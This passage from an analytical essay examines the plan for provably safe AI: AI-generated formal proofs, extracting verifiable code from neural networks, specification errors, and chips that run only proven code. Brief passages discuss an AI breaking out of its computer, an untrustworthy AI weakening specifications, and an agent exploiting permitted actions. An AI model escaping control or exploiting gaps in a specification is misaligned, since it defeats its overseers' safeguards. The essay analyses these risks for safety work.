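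The Fermat result is impressive evidence that AI can manage a very long proof, and the researchers gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to prioritise. But Claude was following a published argument that mathematicians had studied for three decades. Few programs come with a written argument for why they work, and some have bugs that make a proof of correctness impossible. Developers also change their code constantly, whereas a theorem stays the same once someone has proved it. The Fermat proof isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, although Buzzard considers such AI-written formalisations robust enough for others to build on.

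### Attempts at larger systems

Theorem had earlier measured how far models could get without help on a long verification project, *lf-lean*. The models had to translate all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq, into Lean and prove each translation faithful. They completed 97% of them. Theorem's staff then solved six extremely difficult ones by hand in about two person-days, and the models completed the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole project would have taken people about two and three-quarter years of work.

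Most ordinary computers use x86 processors, which have a much more complicated instruction set than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about an entire x86 program running on Linux, including its standard C library code. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. Human experts guided the AI models that worked on the proof, and Zellic and V12 are still working towards a method they can reuse for many programs.

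*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of how much remains to be done. Andrews and Zhang had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 copy the C functions of CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code, line by line into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. By November 2026 the agents had written 613,318 lines with 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and 4,071 functions had passed a review by a second agent. This covered 16% of CPython, with 35% for built-in types such as lists but only 10% for the core of the interpreter.

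The work led to 418 bug reports, including about 55 for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory. But the theorems are about the Lean copies. Andrews and Zhang tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and did not prove that the two match. Anthropic and Theorem's method avoids this weakness because it starts from the compiled code.

Another project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the messaging app Signal from end to end (Gavran 2026, *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*). It is run by the Beneficial AI Foundation, which also helped create the vericoding benchmark. Encrypted messaging is on Tegmark and Omohundro's list of work that could start immediately.

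Many developers use formal methods mainly to find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads the work on Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise one of Anthropic's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome this but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the code is now correct. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from category.xyz, reports that formally verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain also turned up bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed in its review.

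### How much of the work AI has taken over

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted formal verification to be "fully automated". In 2023 they considered it very hard to write code that meets a specification and to prove that it does. Their forecast of automation was right for the proving, which is now largely automatic when the code, an exact specification and a formal model of the machine already exist. People alone could not have done the work on 123 libraries in a few weeks.

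The rest of the work is less automatic. Experts still guide the modelling of x86 programs, and six of the 1,276 statements in Theorem's project needed human help. Some of the OSS-Fuzz targets still have no proof, and most of the code in a system as large as CPython has not yet gone through the process. These gaps may close quickly, given how much changed between 2025 and 2026, but a rule that chips run only proven code would require proofs for the last few per cent of the code as well.

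In the largest study, Anthropic and Theorem also chose a property that is unusually easy to state. "The program never crashes" means the same thing for an XML parser as for an image decoder, so they could apply it to hundreds of test programs. Proving that the libraries do their jobs correctly would require a separate specification for each. Tolmach and Klaus think that as proofs get easier to produce, specifications and models have become the bottleneck. The plan leaves specifications to people, so faster proof search does not remove that work.

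Most of these projects also verify existing code, whereas the plan would have AI write new code and its proof together. Tegmark and Omohundro expected this to be easier in many cases, since the AI can choose a design that is easy to verify. Con-leche and the small Python interpreter show that AI can do this for programs of moderate size with a clear specification. Neither program contains anything like the knowledge in a large neural network, and the plan would eventually need verified code to replace such networks.

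## Replacing neural networks with code that can be verified

AI systems can now prove a great deal about ordinary code, but the most capable AI systems are neural networks, which store almost everything they have learned in numbers called weights. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will mostly not be neural networks, so their plan needs a way to turn what a network has learned into a verifiable program.

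### Why a network might be replaceable

To train a neural network, a computer measures the error in the network's output and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process. This works because the network is differentiable, meaning that the error changes smoothly with the weights. Python programs lack this smoothness. Changing one character usually breaks the program, so a search for the right program has to try an exponentially large number of candidates.

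Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that neural networks are powerful because they are differentiable, not because they are inscrutable. Differentiability helps only during learning. A trained network carries out a fixed calculation, and traditional software can also run in parallel on the same chips. They therefore expect no loss of performance if verified software replaces a trained network. The software might perform better, since older methods beat networks at some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known data points when only a few variables matter.

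Part of this is true by definition, because a trained network is already a program, made up of a fairly short piece of arithmetic and an enormous table of weights. Copying both into Python would preserve the performance but wouldn't make anything easier to prove. The plan needs code with enough structure for a proof to use, and the argument from differentiability doesn't show that such code exists for everything a network can learn.

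Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to get verifiable code. One is to have the AI write down what it has learned. Human brains are inscrutable too, yet physicists have expressed how objects fall as a formula that anyone can program. But humans are the only species that does this well, so Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence to do it. In that case the method would work only once AGI exists, which may be too late.

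The other way is to have a second AI use mechanistic interpretability to study the first one's network. This resembles neuroscience, except that the researcher can read every neuron's activity and the strength of every connection. A group that includes Tegmark has tried it on very small networks.

### From a network to a proven adder

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced a method called MIPS that turns a trained network into Python code. One of their examples is the addition of two binary numbers:

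1. **Training.** The network reads both numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting with the units, and outputs a digit of the sum at each step. Between steps it keeps a memory, which is a short list of numbers. An automated search looks for the smallest network that makes no mistakes on a batch of 65,536 test examples. For addition, it found one with a memory of two numbers and roughly 30 weights in total.
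2. **Simplifying.** The weights look random at first, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. A network could represent "no carry" and "carry" as 0 and 1, or as 7.3 and −2, as long as the later weights compensate. MIPS converts the weights to a standard form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Finding the states.** The memory could hold any pair of values, but 10,000 recorded examples formed just four tight clusters. MIPS treats each cluster as one state. Four states amount to two bits, which turn out to be the digit just written and the carry.
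4. **Writing the code.** A lookup table can now list the next state for every combination of current state and input digits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the four clusters with two bits, searches for formulas that reproduce the table, and keeps the shortest program.

For addition, the lookup table comes down to four cases:

| Number of 1s among the old carry and the two digits | Digit written | New carry |
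| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS expressed this in two lines of Python, `next_a = b ^ c ^ d` and `next_b = b+c+d>1`. Here b is the old carry, c and d are the two digits, and `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the method children learn at school, but neither the network nor MIPS had any instructions about carrying.

In the last step, Michaud and colleagues converted the program to Dafny and added by hand the annotations needed for a proof, including a loop invariant for the carry. Dafny then confirmed that the program always gives the same result as Dafny's built-in addition. The proof covers only ten-digit binary numbers, from 0 to 1,023, although Tegmark described it in his 2023 talk as a proof for "any numbers whatsoever". It also ignores a final carry, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0. There are only about a million pairs of such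 numbers, so a computer could have tested them all.

The proof covers only the program and doesn't show that the program matches the network. Tegmark and Omohundro don't need to show this, since the program replaces the network. If an error in MIPS's extraction had produced a faulty adder, the proof would have failed.

### How far extraction has got

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the failures came from extracting a program from the trained network. They gave the same tasks to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, which saw examples of inputs and outputs and had three attempts to write a program. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not.

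None of the 32 solved tasks needed a memory of more than seven numbers, while the most demanding task in the set needed 81. But MIPS also failed on some networks with small memories. The one for adding in base 3 had a memory of two numbers, just like the one for binary, and the one for keeping track of the largest number so far had a memory of only one. Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. Sometimes noise blurred the clusters, which put a few wrong entries in the lookup table. Other times the network calculated with continuous quantities and had no small set of states to find.

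Successful extraction doesn't always give readable code. The program for adding up the last five numbers in a list includes the line `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`, whose purpose few people would guess. But a verifier could still check the program against the readable specification "output the sum of the last five numbers".

MIPS works on recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. Modern language models are transformers, which can process all the earlier text at once through a mechanism called attention. Transformers also tend to store several features in overlapping sets of numbers, which makes each feature hard to isolate. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid this by designing a new kind of transformer. It keeps every variable separate, uses attention only to fetch values, and does its arithmetic in tiny sub-networks that usually have two inputs. Training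 gradually forces it to replace soft mixtures of options with definite choices. They extracted programs about as successfully as MIPS on the tasks both could attempt, and could also handle continuous quantities. But their method doesn't work on language models already trained in the usual way.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) turns small transformers of a standard design into programs. It first translates the whole network into a language whose basic operations match a transformer's. The translation is exact if a linear formula can replace the network's layer normalisation, but it can be enormous. The method then removes every part that makes little difference to the output. For one network trained to find the most common character in a text, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count how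 often each character occurs and choose the one with the highest count.

The networks were trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols, then tested on inputs of up to 150. Where a network could handle the longer inputs, extraction worked for all eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as balanced brackets). It failed in all six cases where the network could not. A simple general rule works at any length, so these six networks had probably learned many special cases for which no short program exists.

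They counted a program as successful if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. That much agreement is enough to reveal which algorithm a network uses, but not enough to replace the network without losing performance.

### Proving things about the network itself

If nobody can turn a network into simpler code, it may still be possible to prove properties of the network itself. Neural network verifiers do this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron subtracts y from x and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must be between 0.1 and 0.5. The verifier calculates such ranges for every layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for any other label, the network will answer "stop sign" for every input within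 the starting ranges.

Simple ranges quickly become too wide because they ignore how quantities are related. If x is between 0 and 1, the range computed for x − x is −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0. Better verifiers track such relationships and split the inputs into smaller regions when the ranges are still too wide, but both techniques take more computing time.

An annual competition gives an idea of the problems that researchers in this field now attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, including these:

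| Network | Weights | Property to prove or refute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Limited changes in sensor readings have a limited effect on the estimate |
| Small image classifier (transformer) | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to selected pixels, from one pixel to the whole image |

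These are the competition's problems, and the verifiers could run out of time on any of them. The people who contributed the transformer problems made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. A language model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times as large as VGGNet-16.

The properties are also very local. Most properties for image classifiers apply only to small changes to one particular picture. Text has no close equivalent, because a small change such as adding the word "not" should often change the answer.

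Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how well a network performs across all its possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, but takes a lot of computation.

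They looked for shorter proofs by working out how the networks do the task. A network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to most. One proof uses the network's structure to show that if it answers correctly on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on related inputs with four. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations. A proof has to assume the worst case for any part of the calculation it doesn't account for.

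| Method | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Best of the still shorter proofs | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, which shows that understanding a network can make proofs about it much shorter. But an attacker needs only one mistake, and the proof allows for mistakes on about 790,000 inputs.

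The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that errors compound. Gross and colleagues found that small approximation errors in several parts of the network could, in the worst case, combine into an error far larger than the real one. If each layer can double the error from the layer before, ten layers can multiply it by 1,024. In practice the errors may largely cancel out, but a proof cannot rely on this unless someone explains why they do, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short explanation.

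Researchers had to write the earlier compact proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them automatically with a crosscoder, a tool trained to describe the activity in all of a network's layers using a single list of features. When tried on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound within a single layer of one type, but the possible error for the whole model was so large that the bound guaranteed nothing.

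For now, compact proofs may be more useful for judging explanations of neural networks than for guaranteeing safety. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this purpose because a more accurate explanation leads to a shorter proof or a tighter bound. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to help explain an image network, by finding a small part of it that provably agrees with the whole network over a continuous range of inputs.

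### Whether a language model would fit into code

All the networks that these researchers turned into programs had learned a single, well-defined task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training text is so varied, but that it might contain small programs for particular jobs. Researchers have already found one in real language models, a mechanism that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it.

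Tegmark is more optimistic because he thinks the vast majority of a large language model's weights store facts rather than algorithms. For example, his group found that Meta's Llama 2 had stored a map of the world. Developers could move the facts to a database, which would leave a much smaller algorithm to extract and verify.

Replacing a neural network with verifiable code could work well for facts such as the locations of cities. But much of what a language model can do, such as judging whether a joke is cruel or what a vague request means, depends on weighing many weak clues rather than on a list of facts or a precise algorithm. A programmer could write this weighing as a formula with millions of learned numbers, but the result would be a neural network again.

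There is little direct evidence about how much performance would remain after replacing a neural network with code, but the crosscoder study offers a hint. Replacing the activity in one layer of the story-writing model with the crosscoder's reconstruction preserved over 90% of that layer's contribution to performance in the first layer, but only 13% in the last. A larger crosscoder with more training would probably do better, but an extraction method that started from such a poor description would lose at least as much.

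In his 2025 talk, Tegmark suggested that the problem might shrink as AI improves. He noted that cats can't write code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. He conjectured that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. On that view, an AI close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting what it knows as provably safe code.

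AI systems have become much better at writing verified programs. But programs such as the proof checker con-leche draw mostly on knowledge that people had already written down, whereas the conjecture is about knowledge that exists only in a network's weights. Face recognition is a discouraging example, because people do it effortlessly but programmers could not write down how, and good software for it came from training neural networks.

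Even if the conjecture is true, the code could still lack much of the network's knowledge. Suppose one AI has 100 units of knowledge and can export 20% of it, and its successor has 1,000 units and can export half. The exported fraction more than doubles, but the amount not exported grows from 80 units to 500.

One objection is that this approach is uncompetitive. If the verified program can do less than the network it came from, a company that sells access to the network will have the better product, and a government that uses the network will have an advantage over one that doesn't. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, but so far the evidence comes from toy tasks. They also argue that safety is worth "a fair amount of inconvenience and possibly large amounts of expense", and that the law should require chips that run only proven code. That would remove the competitor's advantage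 only if nearly everyone accepted the rule, and the more useful the forbidden networks were, the harder it would be to enforce.

Tegmark and Omohundro also have a fallback that doesn't require anyone to understand the network. People could keep it and require proofs only about its outputs. For example, if a network draws up a railway timetable, a short program can check that no two trains are ever on the same stretch of track at the same time. The railway can reject any timetable that fails, so it doesn't matter how the network produced it or whether the network is trustworthy. Provable contracts would apply the same idea to physical actions.

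The fallback avoids the extraction problem and much of the performance loss, since the network can keep doing what it does best. But it requires someone to state exactly what makes an output safe, which is fairly easy for a timetable and much harder for medical advice or a persuasive argument. The fallback also runs into a conflict like the one McCluskey noticed about training, because the unproven network still has to run somewhere.

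## Whether the specification says what people mean

Someone has to write the formal specification, whether people replace a neural network with verified code or keep the network and check its outputs. If the specification differs from what its author meant, even a perfect checker and a highly capable AI prover will guarantee the wrong property.

Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example in his Xena post on AI-written proofs. Someone who wants to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might write:

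`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n does not equal c^n. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, which the author forgot to require.

This mistake would do little damage. Nobody can prove a false statement, so failed attempts to prove this one would soon lead someone to reread it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to reread the statement.

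*FaithformBench* (Cornish et al., 2026) tested eight AI systems that translate mathematics into formal language, using some steps that were deliberately wrong. Tolmach and Klaus highlight the step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. One system translated the step with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean can prove the wrong answer. Among the systems trained specially for translation, those that handled correct steps better were also more likely to turn wrong steps into provable statements.

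### What a sorting program has to do

Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that no number in the output be larger than the next one. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The obvious repairs leave gaps too. For the input 3, 1, 3 the right output is 1, 3, 3, but most versions of the specification also allow something else:

| Requirement added to "the output is in order" | Wrong output still allowed |
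| --- | --- |
| None | An empty list |
| The output is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| The output contains the same values as the input | 1, 3 |
| Both of these | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each value occurs exactly as often as in the input | None |

Even the last version doesn't limit how long the program may take or forbid it from sending the list to a stranger.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a very similar gap in an AI-written specification. The program was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still comply.

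### Buzzard's four tests

Buzzard suggests asking four questions before believing that AI-written Lean code proves a theorem:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as people understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

A computer can check that a proof compiles, which axioms it uses and whether kernels accept it, although a long proof may need a large machine. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem takes someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics.

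Problems also tend to show up in that comparison. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, the owners of a small website describe applying the four questions to 26 of their own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 had a similar problem on a larger scale. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formal work was finished. Still, readers could not assume that Lean had checked a paper's main result just because the paper came with Lean code.

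Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

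This evidence rules out one kind of error. If the definitions had left out a group, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But if one entry's definition had been loose enough to include extra groups, the theorem would have been easier to prove, so the proof wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

Even if people need to understand only the specification and the checker, as Tegmark and Omohundro promise, they can therefore still have a lot to understand. These definitions are almost 20 times as long as Metamath's checker, and a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs over 10,000 lines. A shared library that experts have already examined helps a great deal, as it did with the Riemann hypothesis. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry that rushing to build such a library with AI would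 probably do lasting damage.

### Errors in AI-written specifications for programs

Mathematicians can compare a formal statement with the theorem in a paper, but for most software the only description of what a program should do is a few sentences of English. Several recent studies have measured how well AI turns such descriptions, or the code itself, into specifications.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues had five language models write specifications and proofs for 762 Rust programs. The verifier accepted about 7,100 of the results. They then checked whether each specification ruled anything out, whether it gave the right verdict on test cases, and whether it was equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. That figure understates how well the models did, since many specifications failed only because their equivalence was not proved. But 23.6% of the accepted specifications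 failed on a test case. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also old now.

The group picked out 61 reference specifications that looked suspicious and judged 36 of them probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

*Re:Form* (2025) reports that in 115 failures by a small model, 60 of the specifications were too weak. A specification can also be wrong because the model has copied a bug from the program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models English descriptions of tasks, each with a C program that did the task wrongly, and did not tell them the programs were faulty. A faithful specification should make verification of such a program fail, but only about a quarter of the 903 programs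 got a specification that did so for the right reason.

Most of the other attempts failed harmlessly, for example because the verifier could not read the specification. The dangerous outcome, a faulty program that passes, occurred in 185 of 2,709 attempts, or about 7%. In 111 of these, the model had adapted its specification to the bug, and in the other 74 the specification was too weak to expose it. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, let through 33 faulty programs, 27 of them because it had adapted its specification to the bug. All three models ran with reasoning mode off and would probably do better with it on.

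Tegmark and Omohundro propose writing the specification before the code, so that a model cannot copy a faulty program's mistakes into the specification. But leading models often fail to write a faithful specification even for problems that they can solve correctly in code. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found this using problems from programming contests, along with inputs that people had devised to break one another's solutions. A second AI judging the specifications missed 26% of the failures. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in graduate-level mathematics in *Beyond Compilation*, where 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful.

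The formal model of a program can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially returned the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

### Whether AI could ever translate perfectly

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the problem will not go away as AI improves, because no AI can translate ordinary mathematical language faithfully in every case. They imagine a harmless-looking passage in a textbook:

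1. The author picks a polynomial p(n, x1, …, xk) with whole-number coefficients.
2. The author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p(n, x1, …, xk) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
3. The author defines r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

If N exists, the remark is true and easy to translate. If the equation has a solution for every n, then N does not exist, r means nothing, and a faithful translator has to refuse. So the translator has to find out whether N exists. Mathematicians showed in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this type, whether it has a solution. Deciding whether some n leaves the equation without a solution is even harder, because even a machine that could solve the halting problem couldn't do it for every polynomial.

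Letting the AI try translations until Lean accepts one does not help, because Lean can accept a wrong translation. Take p = x1 + x2 − n. For every n, the equation p = 0 has the solution x1 = n and x2 = 0, so N doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

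Default values like this could do real harm in a safety specification. Suppose a specification requires a controller's longest possible delay to be under 10 milliseconds, and defines "longest possible" with Lean's standard function for the least upper bound of a set of real numbers. That function returns 0 when the set has no upper bound, so a controller whose delays could grow without limit would meet the requirement.

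The theorem matters less in practice. Like Rice's theorem, it concerns getting every case right, which people cannot do either, so it gives no reason to prefer a human translator. A translator may also ask the author what they meant, or require a proof that N exists before continuing. People who write safety specifications can avoid such definitions. Bastounis and colleagues have ruled out a perfect general-purpose translator, but an AI may still translate a login rule correctly every time.

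Some of Bastounis and colleagues' practical examples are also less relevant to proof-carrying code. In one, they gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked for the same argument in Lean, but it returned a correct proof instead. They also found that a lemma in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations states a stronger estimate than the matching Lean code proves. Such mismatches leave open whether the English proof is right, but they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. A chip would check only the formal proof, so an error in the English version would not affect the check.

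In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a reader named Jack McCarthy examined it and could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking.

### Keeping people in charge of the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro leave the specification to people, with help from AI. People could not delegate the whole job to AI anyway, because some choices depend on what they want. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that one sentence can have several faithful formal translations. "Users get three attempts at the password" could mean three per day or three in total, and the computer's owner has to choose.

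People also write incomplete specifications, and Bursuc and colleagues traced some of the trivial solutions in their benchmark to these. Someone needs to check the specification no matter who writes it, and researchers have tried several ways to make checking easier.

One way to check a specification is to test it as programmers test code. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) does this in Dafny. For a sorting program, a test might state that the input 3, 1, 3 gives 1, 3, 3. Dafny has to prove this from the specification alone. If the specification also allows 1, 1, 3, the proof fails, even if the program sorts correctly. In the study's 110 programs, such tests consistently exposed specifications that were too weak.

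*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes another method. AI models turned 150 traffic rules into logic, translated the logic back into English, and turned that English into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. Equivalence is some evidence that the translation is faithful, but a model that misreads a rule might misread it the same way twice.

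*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys interactive methods, in which the user decides what should happen in specific cases where the likely misreadings would give different results. These methods suit people who know what they want but can't read formal logic.

An AI that helps write a specification may be untrustworthy, so it is safest to let it only add requirements on what the program does. These additions cannot permit anything the human version ruled out, and at worst they make the specification impossible to meet. The AI should not be free to rewrite definitions or add preconditions, because each precondition exempts some inputs from the guarantee.

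### From login rules to "don't harm humans"

Tegmark and Omohundro would start with the easiest properties, and their examples get harder as they move from data inside a computer towards human welfare.

The rule that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials is among the easier ones to specify, but it still takes some care. A first attempt might be "if an account is open, someone has entered its password", but once the owner has logged in, that rule lets a stranger use the account from another machine. A better version requires a correct password for each session and ends the session when the user logs out. Every term in it refers to data that the computer holds, so an engineer can probably get it right after a few corrections. A thief with a stolen password would still comply with the rule, because it doesn't require that the person entering the password be the account's owner.

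The principle of least privilege, which requires that a program have access only to what it needs for its legitimate purpose, is harder to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether anyone can formalize it. The proofs about seL4 already show that programs cannot exceed the permissions they have, but not whether they need those permissions. For a program with a complete specification, an engineer could remove each permission in turn and check whether the program still does its job. Nobody has a complete specification for an AI assistant whose task is to "sort out my finances", and people have to decide whether a purpose is legitimate.

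They also ask which principles like those of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov can and should be made precise. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless that would break the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. The order of priority is easy to formalise, but the content of the laws is not. At any moment, someone is coming to harm whom a capable robot might have helped, so the clause about inaction would require comparing each action with everything else the robot could have done.

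"Do not harm humans" is the hardest requirement to specify, although it is easy to write in symbols: for every action a and person p, not Harms(a, p). *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) explains that this achieves little because a formalisation depends on a vocabulary, an intended meaning for each term, and a background theory. Here the theory would have to settle which actions count as harm, including cases such as a surgeon's cut, which injures a patient in order to help, and an honest diagnosis, which may cause great distress. It would also have to predict consequences, such as whether a given DNA sequence is dangerous.

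Nearly every action carries some risk, so a usable rule also needs a limit on risk. Suppose the rule allows an action to expose each person to at most a one-in-a-million chance of death. An action that affects all eight billion people on Earth could comply and still kill 8,000 of them on average. A limit on total expected deaths would prevent this, but people would have to agree on the number and on whose estimates to use.

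In practice, people write rules about things they can measure rather than about harm itself. Traffic law sets speed limits and rights of way, and AI can already formalise many of these rules. A driver can obey all of them and still hit a child who runs into the road. The simple, coarse rules Omohundro offered in his reply to McCluskey will sometimes permit harm for the same reason.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect "huge wins" for AI safety from proving the easily specified properties alone, and they have a good case for computer security. Someone trying to steal a powerful AI model, or an AI trying to break out of the computer it runs on, will often need a software flaw. Proofs about logins and memory access can remove whole classes of these flaws without anyone having to define harm.

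A proof that a system meets its specification only stops attacks that would violate the specification. An AI agent whose owner has given it his passwords does not violate a login rule when it empties his bank account. Neither does a paying customer who asks a model for help with a biological weapon. Tegmark and Omohundro complain that some AI systems have almost unrestricted access to the world. They argue for proof on the grounds that a superhuman adversary will find any gap people leave. Such an adversary could also find harmful actions that the specification permits, and would not need a flaw in the proof to take them.

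## Hardware that runs only proven code

A specification and a proof restrain an attacker only if the attacker's computer cannot run programs that lack them. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips, including the GPUs that run AI, to enforce this requirement. Nobody sells such a chip yet, but most of its parts exist in other products, and researchers have proved some very small devices correct down to their circuits.

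### From power-on to a signed report

Tegmark and Omohundro do not describe the inside of the chip. One could build it by combining the way secure computers start today with Necula and Lee's method of checking code. The table lists the steps and what people have to trust at each one. A private key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

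| Step | What happens | What people have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Start | The processor begins with a small program that the maker stored in read-only memory, along with a public key | The maker stored the right program and key, and nobody can replace them |
| 2. Load | This program checks the signature on the next piece of software and starts it, and each later piece checks the one after it | The signature scheme, and whoever holds the private key |
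| 3. Receive | A program arrives with a proof, and the chip looks up its own copy of the specification | The specification states what people want |
| 4. Check | The proof checker confirms that the proof applies to exactly this program | The checker, its logic and the formal description of the processor |
| 5. Run | The processor executes the program | Nothing alters the program after the check, and the processor works as described |
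| 6. Report | The chip signs a statement of what it ran | Nobody has copied the chip's signing key |

The report in step 6, known as attestation, lets someone find out remotely what the chip has run. That person sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number together with cryptographic fingerprints of its software, and the person checks the signature against the maker's list of genuine chips. The random number prevents the chip's owner from reusing an old report.

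The maker could avoid the private key in step 2 by storing the proof checker permanently in the chip. But then nobody could repair the checker, and Lean's kernel needed several repairs in 2026 alone.

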